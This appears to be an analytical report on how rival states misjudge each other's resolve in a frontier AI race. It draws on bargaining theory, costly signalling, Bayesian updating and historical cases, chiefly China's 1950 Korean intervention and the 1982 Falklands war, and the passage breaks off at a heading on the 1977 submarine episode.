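# How rival states may misread each other's resolve in an AI development race

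## What resolve is and how a rival tries to read it

In the study of international politics, resolve means how much loss or risk a state will accept to get or prevent an outcome. Governments cannot observe a rival's resolve directly, so they infer it from the rival's speeches, budgets, deployments and past conduct. They have often been wrong, and some of these mistakes have led to war. Most scholarship on resolve grew out of disputes over territory, alliances and nuclear weapons. The same problem now arises over frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, as governments come to see it as a source of national power.

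The problem is pressing because one state might pull far ahead. Several American companies openly aim to build AI that outperforms people at most or all cognitive tasks. AI that far exceeds people at nearly all intellectual work is called superintelligence, and some writers expect its first owner to gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that its holder could impose its will on rivals and keep doing so. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, think it far from clear that such a lead is possible, since the holder would have to reduce the harm from a retaliatory attack to a level it could bear. They worry that a rival's fear of such a lead could be dangerous anyway. A government that expected another state to use the lead against its survival might turn to preventive attack, meaning sabotage or force used now to stop a rival from becoming much stronger later. Whether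 it would attack depends on its resolve, which the leading state has to guess.

### Capability, intention, resolve and restraint

Suppose state A runs a project to build superintelligence and state B dislikes it. A's intelligence services may have a decent estimate of how many advanced chips B owns. The estimate helps A judge B's capability, meaning what B is able to do, but not what B would do to stop the project. B might protest and then accept the project, or it might cut off trade, sabotage A's data centres, or go to war.

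In *Hypotheses on Misperception*, the political scientist Robert Jervis used "intention" to mean the ways a state feels it will act across a wide range of future contingencies. These are rarely worked-out plans, and Jervis added that a government may not know how it would act. If B intends to oppose A's project, B's resolve is how much it will sacrifice to do so.

A state's strength is a poor guide to its resolve. Jervis (1988) argued in *War and Misperception* that states go to war much more often because of what they expect to happen if they don't fight than because victory attracts them, partly because losses hurt more than gains gratify. Japan's leaders in 1941 overestimated their chances against the United States, but in Jervis's account they did not need to expect victory to attack. Avoiding war meant giving up their domination of China, which they equated with national survival. A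 state that is losing an AI race could reason the same way, so it might have few chips but very high resolve.

The Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 shows the same gap between what a state has and what it will risk. Just Security's *The Path to War is Paved with Obscure Intentions* quotes military scholars who hold that President Kennedy's central question was how far the Soviet Union would go. Kennedy could not answer that from estimates of the number of missiles in Cuba and their flight times.

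Restraint, the last of the four, is the willingness not to use an advantage against a rival. In the example, this is what B needs to know about A. If B trusted A's restraint, it would have less reason to take risks to stop the project.

A is trying to predict where B's red lines are and when B will acquiesce. A red line is an act by a rival that a state says, or privately decides, it will answer with force or another heavy penalty. Acquiescence is letting a rival's act pass without serious resistance. A can cross a red line that B never announced, or mistake B's silence for acquiescence when B is still deciding.

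### Why states misstate their resolve

A can't solve this problem simply by asking its rival, and Fearon (1995) explains why in *Rationalist Explanations for War*. Fighting wastes resources, so under fairly mild assumptions some deal exists that both sides would prefer to a war. In his example, two players divide 100 dollars. Each has an even chance of winning the whole sum by fighting, and a fight costs each of them 20 dollars. Fighting is then worth 30 dollars to each player (half of 100, minus 20), so both would prefer any split that gives each of them more than 30.

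The risk of war arises when one side has private information. Suppose that fighting would still cost A 20, but A does not know whether it would cost B 20 or only 5. A moves first and takes a share, and B then acquiesces or fights. If fighting would cost B 20, B will accept being left with 30. If it would cost B only 5, B will fight if left with less than 45. A can therefore safely take 55, or take 70 and risk a fight. Taking 70 brings A 70 if B acquiesces and 30 if B fights, so it is the better choice if A thinks the chance that B is resolute, with a cost of only 5, is below 37.5%. War can therefore occur even if A is neither foolish nor reckless. Fearon proves more generally that, under very broad conditions and provided A's own costs are not too large, the best share for A to take carries some risk of war.

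Suppose B can make an announcement before A makes its demand. Whatever its real costs, B would rather see A take 55 than 70, so both kinds of B announce that they would fight, and A learns nothing. Such statements are called cheap talk because the speaker faces no penalty for making them, whether they are true or false. In Fearon's model, A makes the same demand whatever B announces, and the risk of war does not change.

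Fearon's historical case is July 1914. German leaders had secretly backed Austria's plans to crush Serbia. On 21 July, Russia's foreign minister warned the German ambassador that Russia could not accept military measures against the Serbs. The warning was true, but Berlin had discounted it in advance. Three days earlier, the German secretary of state, Jagow, had written to his ambassador in London that "there is certain to be some blustering in St. Petersburg". He knew that Russia would talk that way whether or not it meant to fight.

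States also have reasons to hide resolve. In the same weeks, the German chancellor, Bethmann Hollweg, concealed how firmly he supported Austria, because the truth would have made Germany look like the aggressor to Social Democrats at home and to the British public. He avoided asking the British government directly what it would do and pretended to go along with its proposal for mediation. Fearon thinks this may be why the British foreign secretary did not see the need for a stronger warning until 29 July, by which time Austria and Germany would have found it harder to back down.

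Japan had a different motive for concealment in 1904. Russian leaders made no real concessions over Korea and Manchuria, largely because they believed Japan would not dare to attack. Japan's chief of staff put the odds of victory at fifty-fifty if the attack came at once, much better than the Russians supposed. Telling them so would not have helped, because they had no reason to believe a bare announcement, and explaining how Japan planned to win would have spoiled the plan. A state that had decided to sabotage a foreign AI project would face a similar choice, since a threat specific enough to convince the target would also show it what to guard.

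### What cheap talk can still convey

Fearon's result depends on how sharply the two sides' interests conflict. Robert Trager notes in *Multi Dimensional Diplomacy* that the economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel, whose model of cheap talk underlies much of this literature, found that communication can be more precise when the parties' interests are closer. On that reasoning, two governments that both fear an AI accident can tell each other useful things about accidents but will have much more trouble talking about who should lead. Fearon also allows exceptions. Cheap talk may credibly show that a state is ready to negotiate seriously, and states that repeatedly meet in similar disputes may have a reputation to protect.

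A further exception matters more for threats. *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy* points out that a threat changes how its target sees the state making it, which can be dangerous because the target may look for allies or strike first. A state that makes the threat anyway has accepted that danger, so even a private threat with no formal penalty can carry information.

Some resolved states will choose not to communicate their resolve, because a rival that suspects nothing does not prepare. So if B is quiet or friendly, it may not much mind A's project, or it may mind a great deal and want A to stay relaxed.

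### Signals and indices

If words are weak evidence, an observer might prefer to watch things that a rival cannot easily arrange. Jervis developed this idea in *The Logic of Images in International Relations* (1970). According to *Robert Jervis Illuminating the Dilemmas of International Politics*, a profile of his work, he distinguished signals, which an actor can send easily, from indices, which are too hard to fake or too closely tied to what the actor is. An index is a fact about a state, such as a deployment or a budget, that observers trust because they think it is hard to fake. For example, a minister's speech about peaceful AI is a signal, while the amount of electricity that a country has connected to its data centres is an index.

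An observer can rely on an index only as far as it believes that nobody would tamper with it. Once B knows that A counts power lines, B has a reason to build some for show or hide the ones it uses, a kind of manipulation Jervis also examined. A second difficulty is that the best indices for AI measure capability rather than resolve. The nearest thing to an index of resolve might be years of spending on the means to damage a foreign AI project, but even that would show only that B had acquired those means, not that it would use them.

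### Four ways to make a signal costly

A costly signal is harder to fake than a plain statement, though not impossible to fake, because it is an act or commitment that would hurt a bluffer more than a sincere sender. *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon 1997) describes two kinds. Leaders can tie their hands by ensuring that they would suffer for breaking their word later, for example with a public pledge that voters would punish them for abandoning. Or they can sink costs by spending resources now that they cannot recover whatever they do later. In the equilibria of Fearon's model, leaders never bluff with either method. They do better on average by tying their hands, but this creates a greater risk of war than sinking costs does, because it makes backing down harder if the rival challenges them.

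In *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, Quek (2020) observes that Fearon's two signals, sunk costs and tied hands, differ both in when the costs are incurred and in whether they depend on later conduct. Sunk costs are incurred now, whatever the state does later, while the costs of tied hands are incurred later and depend on what the state does. Treating timing and dependence on conduct separately gives four types of signal, and Quek named the two that Fearon had not covered.

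| | The sender pays whatever it does afterwards | The price depends on what the sender does afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| **The sender pays now** | Sunk cost: building a military base abroad | Reducible cost: building bomb shelters, which make a later war less costly to fight |
| **The sender pays later** | Installment cost: guarding and staffing the base each year | Tying hands: a public pledge that is costly only to break |

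These costs signal resolve in different ways. A sunk cost is the same for a bluffer and a sincere sender, so it distinguishes them only if the bluffer cares too little about the issue to pay. A state that ties its hands is penalized only if it breaks its word. An installment cost is convincing only if the observer believes the payments will continue, and for some commitments a later government could stop them. A reducible cost is money that a state would have to spend anyway if it fought. Quek compares it to packing one's bags before threatening to move out. The packing proves little by itself, but it leaves less to do on moving day.

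Real signals usually mix these types. Quek estimates that an American nuclear base in a NATO country costs about 260 million dollars a year to maintain, on top of the sunk cost of building it. Kennedy's blockade of Cuba in 1962 put his reputation at stake and committed the navy to months of expense and risk. On the day he announced it, he evacuated the families of personnel at the American base at Guantanamo, which gave him no military advantage but meant that fewer Americans were likely to die in a war. Soviet military intelligence then reported an order for American hospitals to prepare for casualties, and the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev had that report shortly before he wrote his letter of 26 October proposing a settlement. Quek treats the hospital order as a reducible-cost signal that worked. This is plausible, but Khrushchev had also just learned that American forces were on high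 alert and that an American journalist had spoken of an imminent invasion, so nobody can say how much the hospital order influenced him.

CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, has applied the four types to AI. It classes public commitments to test models as tying hands, testing facilities as a sunk cost, continuing checks on chip use in data centres as an installment cost, and investment in more interpretable models as a reducible cost. Most of these would reassure a rival rather than warn it. Some are also hard to classify. For example, CSET counts licensing rules for AI algorithms among sunk costs, but a later government could repeal the rules and avoid further costs.

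A signal's credibility depends on how much a bluffer would lose by sending it, as well as on the type of loss. A state will bluff if it stands to gain more than it would lose, and Patell and Guest use a formal game to support their argument that the gains from a decisive strategic advantage might far outweigh the usual penalties for breaking a promise.

### How far a friendly tone should move an estimate

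Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, shows how much a signal is worth. Suppose that A begins with a 50% estimate that B will acquiesce. Rivals that will acquiesce sound friendly 90% of the time. Rivals that will resist sound friendly 70% of the time, since they too have reasons to be polite. B now sounds friendly. The new estimate is the share of friendly-sounding rivals that go on to acquiesce:

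(0.9 × 0.5) / (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.5) = 0.45 / 0.80 ≈ 0.56

Of 100 rivals that acquiesce, 90 are friendly, and of 100 that resist, 70 are. So 90 of the 160 friendly rivals acquiesce, and A's estimate should rise only slightly, from 50% to about 56%.

If A wrongly believes that a state determined to resist would usually show it, A may assume that resisters sound friendly only 30% of the time. The same calculation then becomes 0.45 / 0.60, and A concludes that B will acquiesce with a probability of 75%. A has heard B correctly, done the arithmetic correctly, and is right about how acquiescing states behave. Its only mistake is about how resisting states behave, and it thinks B is probably not one of them.

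The gap is wide enough to change what A does. In the 100-dollar dispute, A should gamble on taking 70 only if the chance of a resolute B is below 37.5%. If A reads B correctly, it estimates that chance at 44% and should take the safe 55. A's mistaken estimate is 25%, so it tries for 70 and faces a 44% chance of war instead of the 25% it expected. At the true odds, the gamble is worth 52.50 to A on average, less than the safe 55.

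Repeated friendly statements make the error larger. If A treats three of them as independent evidence, its estimate of acquiescence rises from 50% to 68% with the correct figures and to 96% with the mistaken ones. Even 68% is too high if all three statements come from the same diplomatic script. With the correct figures, an unfriendly statement is stronger evidence than a friendly one. It should cut the estimate from 50% to 25%, because few acquiescing states sound unfriendly. A costly act can be stronger evidence still. If 40% of resisters and only 5% of acquiescers would evacuate their citizens from A's territory, an evacuation should lower the estimate from 50% to 11%. In each case, the strength of the evidence depends on how much more often one kind of state would act that way than the other.

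### Two errors with opposite cures

In that example, A underrated its rival's resolve. Governments also overrate hostility, mistaking a frightened or cautious rival for an aggressive one. Jervis notes that both errors have led to wars. In the summer of 1939, Hitler doubted that Britain would fight. Before 1914, British officials argued over whether Germany was bent on expansion, and Jervis thinks we still cannot be sure whether the view that guided British policy was right.

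Jervis linked each error to a model of war. In the deterrence model, an aggressor believes that its opponents are weak in capability or will, and it pushes until they fight. The remedy is firmness, because concessions confirm the aggressor's low opinion of them. In the spiral model, each side mainly wants to be safe, but it arms itself, takes the other's arming as proof of bad intent and arms further. Firmness makes this fear worse, so the two sides need to reassure each other. According to course notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, a state in either model adopts the policy that brings on war because it wrongly expects the other side to comply. The notes add that threats and concessions would sometimes both work and sometimes both fail, but that often one works while the other makes matters worse.

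Suppose state A worries that its rival B doubts its resolve, so it tightens its controls on chip exports and stations soldiers around its AI laboratories. These steps may stop B if it was planning to exploit a weak opponent. But if B was afraid that A meant to use superintelligence against it, they give B more evidence for that fear and more reason to strike while it can. If A instead relaxes its controls and offers to share safety research, a fearful B calms down, but an opportunistic B concludes that pressure works. To choose well, A has to know whether B is fearful or opportunistic, but it has been unable to find that out.

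A government can make both errors at once. MIT OpenCourseWare's notes describe leaders who have contempt for a rival and assume it is too cowardly to stand up to a bully. Leaders who also think the rival is malicious will see every reason to pressure it and no danger in doing so.

Hindsight is of limited help in judging estimates of a rival's resolve. Robert Vansittart, a senior official at the British Foreign Office, read Hitler correctly soon after Hitler took power, but Jervis doubts that Vansittart had better evidence or reasoning than the colleagues who disagreed with him. The appeasers misread Hitler completely, and the anti-appeasers, in Jervis's judgment, failed to see that nothing short of war would stop him. Probability estimates are even harder to check. If an official gives a rival a 75% chance of acquiescing and the rival fights, the estimate hasn't been refuted, because it allowed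 for that outcome. Jervis also suspects that observers too readily attribute surprising behaviour to a rival's motives, and that they may more often have misjudged the rival's situation.

### What makes signals about AI noisy

In an AI race, an observer must also decide whose behaviour counts as the state's. Private companies do most of the leading work, and CSET warns that their motives may diverge from those of the countries where they are based. A rival may not distinguish between a company and its home state. Patell and Guest cite research finding that Chinese military researchers who discussed AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the best human players at the board game Go, consistently linked the company's abilities to American state power. A rival may therefore see a product launch as a move by Washington when the company considers it business.

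AI has both civilian and military uses. Hickey (2024), in *The GPT Dilemma*, studies foundation models, the large general-purpose models that developers adapt to many tasks, and finds these uses hard to tell apart at every stage. Computing power bought for climate research can run military simulations. A language model that answers customers' questions can, with some changes, help analyse intelligence. Hickey concludes that states will struggle to signal purely civilian intentions. In terms of the Bayes example, peaceful and aggressive states buy chips at nearly the same rate, so a purchase should barely change an observer's estimate of which kind of state made it. Inspections could help, but they may also expose military weaknesses when a technology is used throughout both the economy and the armed forces. Hickey leaves open whether AI will make this problem better or worse overall, because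 models can spread large amounts of false information but can also search large amounts of data for signs of military activity.

The different parts of a government rarely send the same signal. A commerce ministry may loosen a rule the same week a legislature demands a tighter one, and a foreign observer has to guess which reflects policy. The people in charge also change. Patell and Guest note that a credible promise from today's officials may not bind their successors, and that the same officials may want different things once overwhelming power is within reach.

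Much of what leaders say about AI is meant for listeners at home. Bethmann shaped his diplomacy in 1914 partly around the Social Democrats, and a leader who promises voters victory in the AI race may have given little thought to how the promise sounds abroad. Tying hands also depends on domestic audiences, because a pledge binds a leader only if somebody will punish them for breaking it. Patell and Guest doubt that American voters would punish a president for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, particularly if breaking it seemed to benefit the United States.

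AI's rapid change also makes it hard for a government to know its own resolve. Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) interviewed senior figures in American national security for *AI and International Security*, a paper from OpenAI, and found none who felt able to predict where AI would lead. Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general, told them that decision-makers hear both that AI will end the human race and that it cannot add four-digit numbers. Even a given model's abilities are not fixed, because many tasks that are beyond it at first become possible with more computing power for reasoning. A government that does not know what a rival's system can do cannot have settled how much it would sacrifice to stop it, and may discover its own red line only after the rival has crossed it.

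## Korea, 1950: China's warning is taken for a bluff

Communist North Korea invaded South Korea on 25 June 1950, and the United States led a United Nations force to the South's defence. By late September that force had routed the invaders, and President Harry Truman's government planned to cross the 38th parallel, the line between the two Koreas, and unify the country. In October, Mao Zedong's government in Beijing, which backed the North and had won China's civil war only the year before, warned that it would not stand by if American troops crossed the parallel. Most officials in Washington thought it was bluffing, and American troops crossed within a week. By the end of November they were retreating from a Chinese army more than four times the size that officials had estimated.

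### From the Taiwan Strait to the Yalu

On 27 June, two days after the invasion, Truman ordered the Seventh Fleet into the strait between mainland China and Taiwan, where Mao's defeated enemy, Chiang Kai-shek, had taken refuge. Truman meant to keep the two sides apart. Mao's government postponed its planned invasion of the island and turned to Korea. In July it formed an army to guard the northeastern border and, if necessary, fight across it. By early August more than 250,000 troops were in position there, and on 18 August Mao ordered them to be ready by the end of September.

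On 15 September General Douglas MacArthur, the UN commander, landed troops at Inchon, far behind the North Korean lines, and the North's army began to collapse. On 27 September Truman authorized him to cross the parallel, provided that neither China nor the Soviet Union had intervened or seemed about to. South Korean units crossed a few days later. Zhou Enlai, China's premier and foreign minister, said in a speech that China would not stand idle if imperialists invaded a neighbour. China Mail's *S. Koreans Cross 38th Parallel* (1950) reported both the crossing and his warning in Hong Kong on 2 October.

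Zhou followed this with a private warning that night. The United States had no diplomatic relations with his government, so he sent it through K. M. Panikkar, the Indian ambassador. In the Wilson Center Digital Archive's *Transcript of Conversation between Zhou Enlai and K.M. Panikkar* (1950), Zhou says that if American troops cross the parallel, China cannot sit by and "will take charge of" the matter, a phrase that leaves open what China would do. Panikkar said that American troops might cross within twelve hours, and that his government would need eighteen hours after receiving his cable to do anything useful. Zhou replied that this was the Americans' affair.

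The warning was clearer by the time it reached the Americans. On 5 October James Webb, the acting secretary of state, passed it to American embassies in a circular, *The Acting Secretary of State to Certain Diplomatic and Consular Offices* (1950). In his version, China would send troops into North Korea if American forces crossed the parallel, but not if only South Koreans did. So vagueness cannot explain why officials dismissed Zhou's warning.

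American troops began crossing the 38th parallel on 7 October, and on 8 October Mao formally ordered his army to intervene. A week later Truman met MacArthur at Wake Island, in the Pacific. The notes in Bradley's *Substance of Statements Made at Wake Island Conference on 15 October 1950* deal mostly with rebuilding Korea and making peace with Japan. Truman's question about the chances of Chinese or Soviet interference came between exchanges about North Korea's currency and war criminals. "Very little," MacArthur answered. He thought China could get 50,000 or 60,000 men across the Yalu, the river on the border, and that his aircraft would slaughter them if they advanced on Pyongyang, the North's capital.

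The main Chinese force began crossing the Yalu four days later. It attacked on 25 October, inflicted heavy losses on South Korean and then American units, and broke off in early November. Korean War Online's *The Chinese Take a Hand*, a chapter of the US Army's official history, records that two of the Army's most senior generals, Omar Bradley and J. Lawton Collins, thought China might be fighting only to save face. MacArthur's headquarters still estimated that there were at most about 70,000 Chinese troops in Korea when he launched a "home by Christmas" offensive on 24 November. There were over 300,000, and their counter-attack the next day shattered the offensive.

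### Why officials discounted the warning

*(Mis)interpreting Threats* (Ovodenko, 2007) examines the American records for September and October and finds that concern about China rose as the many warnings came in, even among officials who never expected a full-scale intervention. A few officials wanted to change the policy. U. Alexis Johnson, of the State Department's Northeast Asian office, thought Zhou was probably bluffing but advised sending only South Korean troops north. According to the version of the warning that had reached Washington, China would have tolerated that. The department's China office, under O. Edmund Clubb, wrote on 3 October that the United States could not safely treat the threat as a bluff. Johnson's advice is more instructive because it shows that an official could share the majority's estimate and still reject its policy, since even a modest chance of war with China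 was a lot to risk for North Korea.

One reason for the doubt was distrust of the messenger. On 2 October CIA analysts rejected earlier warnings from Delhi because they thought India was biased against American actions in Korea. As late as 20 September, Panikkar had also seemed to agree that China was taking no direct part in the war. But the Americans had other sources. Kirk (1950), in *The Ambassador in the Soviet Union (Kirk) to the Secretary of State*, reported on 29 September that the Dutch chargé in Beijing had heard much the same thing. Britain's Foreign Office gave a similar warning, though it doubted that intervening was in China's interest. Distrust of Panikkar made the warning easier to dismiss, but the Americans gave it little more weight when it came from more credible sources.

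Officials also dismissed the warning as talk that committed China to nothing, which on its face it was. Kirk called it a ploy, and others in the State Department thought of it as blackmail. According to Rusk's *Memorandum by the Assistant Secretary of State for Far Eastern Affairs (Rusk)* (1950), MacArthur wondered at Wake Island why the Chinese had "gone out on such a limb" and supposed that they were now greatly embarrassed. He saw that China would lose face by doing nothing, but he took this for a blunder rather than a way of committing itself to fight. After the Americans crossed, Beijing repeated its warning in Hong Kong. The consul there, James Wilkinson, reported on 13 October in *The Consul General at Hong Kong (Wilkinson) to the Secretary of State* (1950) that the news had unsettled the gold market without changing the general view that China was unlikely to fight.

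The British Foreign Office considered Zhou's next threat more carefully. In February 1951, an American diplomat in London reported that officials there had first called it propaganda, but they remembered the previous October and were uneasy that Zhou "may really mean what he says" (Penfield, 1951).

The argument that seems to have reassured people most was that China had missed its best chance to intervene. Kirk reasoned that the logical time had been the summer, when UN forces held only a corner of the peninsula around Pusan and a large Chinese infantry force could have defeated them. *Critical Situations in the Far East*, a CIA estimate of 12 October, made the same point, and MacArthur repeated it to Truman. The argument was probably right about when extra troops would have done most damage, but it was a poor guide to China's intentions because it assumed that Beijing wanted above all to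 help the North win. China's border commanders had met in August and found that they could not be ready that month. Kim Il-sung, the North Korean leader, did not ask for Chinese troops until 1 October. And while Kim was winning, no American army was approaching China's border. China would have been about as likely to stay out in August whether it was determined to fight for that border or to avoid war, so its inaction then was weak evidence of what it would do in October.

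Many officials also treated Beijing as Moscow's subordinate, and so looked for signs of Chinese intentions in Soviet behaviour. When American aircraft attacked a Soviet airfield in the Far East, for example, Soviet diplomats made only a perfunctory complaint. Officials correctly inferred that Stalin did not want a general war, but wrongly concluded that China would stay out of Korea. On the night of 9 October Stalin told Zhou that Soviet aircraft would not cover Chinese troops there. Mao halted his army for a day, consulted his colleagues, and decided to send it in anyway.

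In all this, American officials assumed that the Chinese would weigh the costs as Americans did. China had almost no air force, a tired army and cities open to bombing, and Dean Acheson, the secretary of state, thought intervention would be "sheer madness". Mao knew the dangers, and listed American bombing of Chinese cities and a naval attack on the coast among the possible results of going in. But he expected worse if an American army settled on the Yalu, where it would tie down his forces in the northeast and control Manchuria's electricity supply. Japan's leaders had reasoned in much the same way in 1941, judging war less dangerous than holding back.

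### What secrecy gained and what it cost

China's warning would have been easier to believe if China had acted to back it up. Slantchev's *Feigning Weakness* lists the signs that American officials looked for and did not find. China had sent no large force south of the Yalu, prepared no air-raid defences in Beijing, and mobilized neither its economy nor its manpower. When large forces did cross, China concealed them. The troops marched over mountain roads and hid by day. They had orders to stand still when aircraft passed over, and officers could shoot anyone who moved.

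The economist Thomas Schelling found it hard to explain why China hid its army, since a hidden army could surprise the Americans but not deter them. If China wanted to stop the UN advance at, say, Pyongyang, a conspicuous early entry might have persuaded the Americans to settle for the territory they had.

Slantchev offers an answer in a formal model. One state makes a demand, and a second state either accepts it or fights. The second state does not know whether the first is strong or weak. If it fights, it can also buy extra forces, which are worth the cost only against a strong opponent. Suppose the forces would cut a strong opponent's chance of victory from 70% to 40%, but a weak one's only from 30% to 20%, and that they cost as much as a 20-point change is worth to the second state. If the opponent is equally likely to be strong or weak, the average gain is exactly 20 points, so the second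 state should buy the forces only if it thinks its opponent is more likely to be strong. A strong state that passes for weak therefore enters the war with a 70% chance of victory instead of 40%.

That gives a strong state two conflicting aims. It must look strong to get a good settlement, but if the talks fail it will wish it had looked weak. In the equilibria Slantchev describes, a strong state sometimes makes the modest demand that a weak state would make, accepting a worse bargain in return for surprise if war comes anyway. If states behave this way, an observer cannot treat the absence of a costly signal as proof of weakness. Slantchev thinks the usual logic of crisis bargaining justified the Americans' inference, even though it was badly wrong.

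Korea fits well but not perfectly. When Zhou spoke to Panikkar, China had not yet sent its army across the Yalu, so secrecy did not undermine the October warning. By the time the army crossed, the Americans were long past the line Zhou had warned them not to cross. Secrecy instead deprived China of a second chance to deter them, in the five weeks between the first Chinese crossings and MacArthur's offensive, though by then Mao may no longer have wanted to. In a separate study of China's wars in Korea, India and Vietnam, Quek compared Chinese signals just before and just after each decision to fight, and found that they changed in ways that reflect a government's different incentives once it has chosen war. Also, without Soviet air cover, an army that revealed itself to deter the Americans might not have survived to fight.

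A more open deployment might also have failed to convince American officials. By early September the CIA knew of some 210,000 Chinese troops in Manchuria, and Wilkinson told Acheson that any troops there were meant to impress the Americans. So officials could dismiss the preparations they saw as a show, and treat the lack of other visible preparations as proof that China was bluffing. An army dug in around the roads north of Pyongyang would have been harder to dismiss, but it might not have stopped MacArthur.

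### American assurances

Beijing did not believe American reassurances, just as Washington did not believe Zhou's warning. The day before Truman approved crossing the 38th parallel, a State Department planner proposed public assurances that the crossing was not a prelude to an attack on China or the Soviet Union. Acheson and his colleagues said repeatedly that they wanted to confine the war to Korea. After American aircraft hit targets in Manchuria, which Washington said was an accident, the United States offered to let a UN commission investigate. Truman made MacArthur withdraw a belligerent statement about Taiwan, and forced out his defence secretary, Louis Johnson, who had endorsed talk of preventive war.

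Some of these steps hurt Truman politically at home, but American actions gave Beijing stronger reasons for fear. Within three months, the United States had put a fleet between Mao and Taiwan, increased its commitments to Chiang, and gone from defending South Korea to trying to abolish North Korea. It had originally planned to stop at the 38th parallel, so Chinese leaders had reason to doubt that its promise to stop at the Yalu would last any longer. Washington could also have issued the same denials just as easily if they had been false.

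American officials had information about how this looked from Beijing. In his telegram of 29 September, Kirk called the threats a probable bluff, but he also passed on Panikkar's report that Chinese leaders were convinced the Americans meant to carry the war into Manchuria and restore Chiang to power. Ovodenko finds that Acheson and Truman nonetheless assumed the Chinese would recognize their good intentions if Americans restated them often enough. Even after the first Chinese attacks, State Department officials granted in an assessment that Beijing regarded the UN forces as hostile, "however mistaken it may be". They understood the Chinese fear but treated it as an error for China to correct.

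A more concrete offer came only two days before MacArthur attacked. Holmes (1950) reported in *The Chargé in the United Kingdom (Holmes) to the Secretary of State* that on 22 November the British envoy in Beijing told a Chinese vice foreign minister that UN forces would respect the frontier, and then suggested a demilitarized zone in North Korea. The vice minister asked whether this was an official proposal, and the envoy said it was only his personal view.

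### Whether a halt would have kept China out

Historians have disagreed for decades about whether the United States could have avoided war with China. Allen Whiting, whose *China Crosses the Yalu* (1960) set the terms of the debate, argued that China would have stayed out if American forces had stopped at the 38th parallel. He worked without Chinese archives. Documents and memoirs that began to appear in the 1980s showed how early Mao had started preparing. At a Politburo meeting on 4 August, weeks before Inchon, he said that an American victory would make the United States more arrogant and that China would have to help the Koreans by sending volunteers, with the timing still to be decided.

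In *China's Road to the Korean War*, Chen (1994) objected to accounts in which China merely reacts to American moves. He argued that Mao went to war largely to keep up the momentum of revolution at home and to support it in the rest of Asia. A halt at the parallel would have done little for either aim. Shen Zhihua, who has used both Chinese and Russian archives, finds instead that security concerns were paramount, according to a review from USC. A leader who cares mainly about security might accept a halt that left North Korea between his border and the American army.

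The most telling evidence is a message Mao sent Stalin at almost the same time as Zhou was warning Panikkar. A Chinese collection of Mao's papers includes a telegram dated 2 October in which Mao tells Stalin that China has decided to send troops. In the copy that reached Moscow on 3 October, now in the Wilson Center Digital Archive (1950), Mao instead wrote that China had planned to send several divisions once the enemy advanced north of the parallel, but that on reflection this might have "extremely serious consequences". Mao most likely drafted the first message and sent the second. His colleagues then argued about intervention for most of a week.

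If so, Zhou drew a red line that his government had not yet decided to defend. An American who had read Mao's message to Stalin on 3 October would have concluded that China was bluffing, and would have been wrong by 8 October. Officials in Washington were trying to judge China's resolve before China had made up its mind, and their own advance helped to bring about the decision to fight. The message counts against the idea that intervention was certain from August onwards. It also ties the original plan to an advance past the parallel, which gives Whiting's claim more support than Chen's account would suggest. Halting at the parallel would probably have kept China out that autumn, but with a quarter of a million Chinese troops on the border and Taiwan still in dispute, it might not have kept the peace for long.

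The case for a later halt, at the narrow neck of the peninsula between Pyongyang and Wonsan, is weaker. Thomas Christensen, who studied Mao's wartime telegrams, thinks that once the Americans had crossed the parallel, stopping short of the Yalu would probably not have prevented a larger war. On 14 October Mao told Zhou that his troops would set up a defensive line north of the neck. If the UN forces did not attack it within six months, the Chinese would hold back until their preparations were complete, then launch an offensive towards Pyongyang and Wonsan. A UN army that stopped at the neck would have faced a Chinese army already inside Korea and preparing to push it back. Still, the plan left several months for talks. Neither side had arranged any, but if the British envoy's suggestion had been made officially in October, it might have led to some. By late November the Chinese had beaten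 American troops once and had much less reason to accept a buffer.

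## Argentina in 1982 and Iraq in 1990: friendly relations are taken for consent

Argentina in 1982 and Iraq in 1990 went to war after Washington had done very little to warn them against it. Argentina's military rulers were on good terms with President Ronald Reagan's administration when they invaded the Falkland Islands, a British territory, on 2 April 1982, and they expected it to stay neutral. Saddam Hussein invaded Kuwait on 2 August 1990, eight days after the American ambassador had told him that President George H. W. Bush wanted better relations with Iraq. The United States helped to defeat both countries, and critics have argued ever since that American friendliness misled them. The evidence for this is fairly good for Argentina and much weaker for Iraq.

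### What Argentina could see of Britain

Britain had held the Falklands since 1833, and Argentina had never given up its claim. About 1,800 people lived there, nearly all of them British and determined to stay so. From 1966 British governments were ready to discuss sovereignty, but they would not transfer it without the islanders' agreement, which never came. General Leopoldo Galtieri, the head of Argentina's army, became president in December 1981 with the backing of the navy, the service most hawkish about the islands. In January 1982, twelve months before the 150th anniversary of the British occupation, his government proposed a year of regular talks that would end with Britain recognizing Argentine sovereignty.

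After the war, six senior British politicians and former officials read the government's secret papers on the dispute. Their report, *Falkland Islands Review* (Franks, Barber and colleagues, 1983), lists British acts that Argentina could have taken as signs of fading interest in the islands. In late 1976 the Argentine navy put men on Southern Thule, an uninhabited British island far to the southeast. Britain protested through diplomatic channels but did not tell its own public, who found out only in May 1978. British intelligence learned that the Argentines had expected a stronger reaction. Argentines were still on the island in 1982. Britain also kept selling arms to Argentina, declined to lengthen the Falklands' runway, and passed a nationality law that denied some islanders full citizenship.

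In June 1981 the British government announced that it would withdraw HMS Endurance, an ice-patrol ship that spent each southern summer in the area and was the navy's only regular presence there. Lord Carrington, the foreign secretary, had objected that Argentina would see this as a loss of will to defend the islands. Newspapers in Buenos Aires reported that Britain was "abandoning the protection of the Falkland Islands". In September an intelligence report quoted an Argentine diplomatic view that the decision was a deliberate political gesture and could not be just a way to save money. Carrington asked the defence secretary, John Nott, to reconsider. Nott refused, partly because the garrison of about 40 marines would remain.

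Britain's decision to withdraw HMS Endurance gave Argentina some evidence that Britain might not want to keep the Falklands. A government that secretly wanted to be rid of the islands would have been glad to lose the ship, while one that meant to keep them would have given it up only if money was short. But money was short, and the decision showed only how much Britain would pay each year to protect islands that nobody had attacked. It was weak evidence of what Britain would do after an invasion, when the government's own survival would also be at stake. David Owen, a former foreign secretary, had believed since 1977 that Argentina would badly misread a withdrawal. Yet in a debate that the Margaret Thatcher Foundation has published, he told Parliament that blaming the invasion on that decision alone went too far.

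### The submarine of 1977

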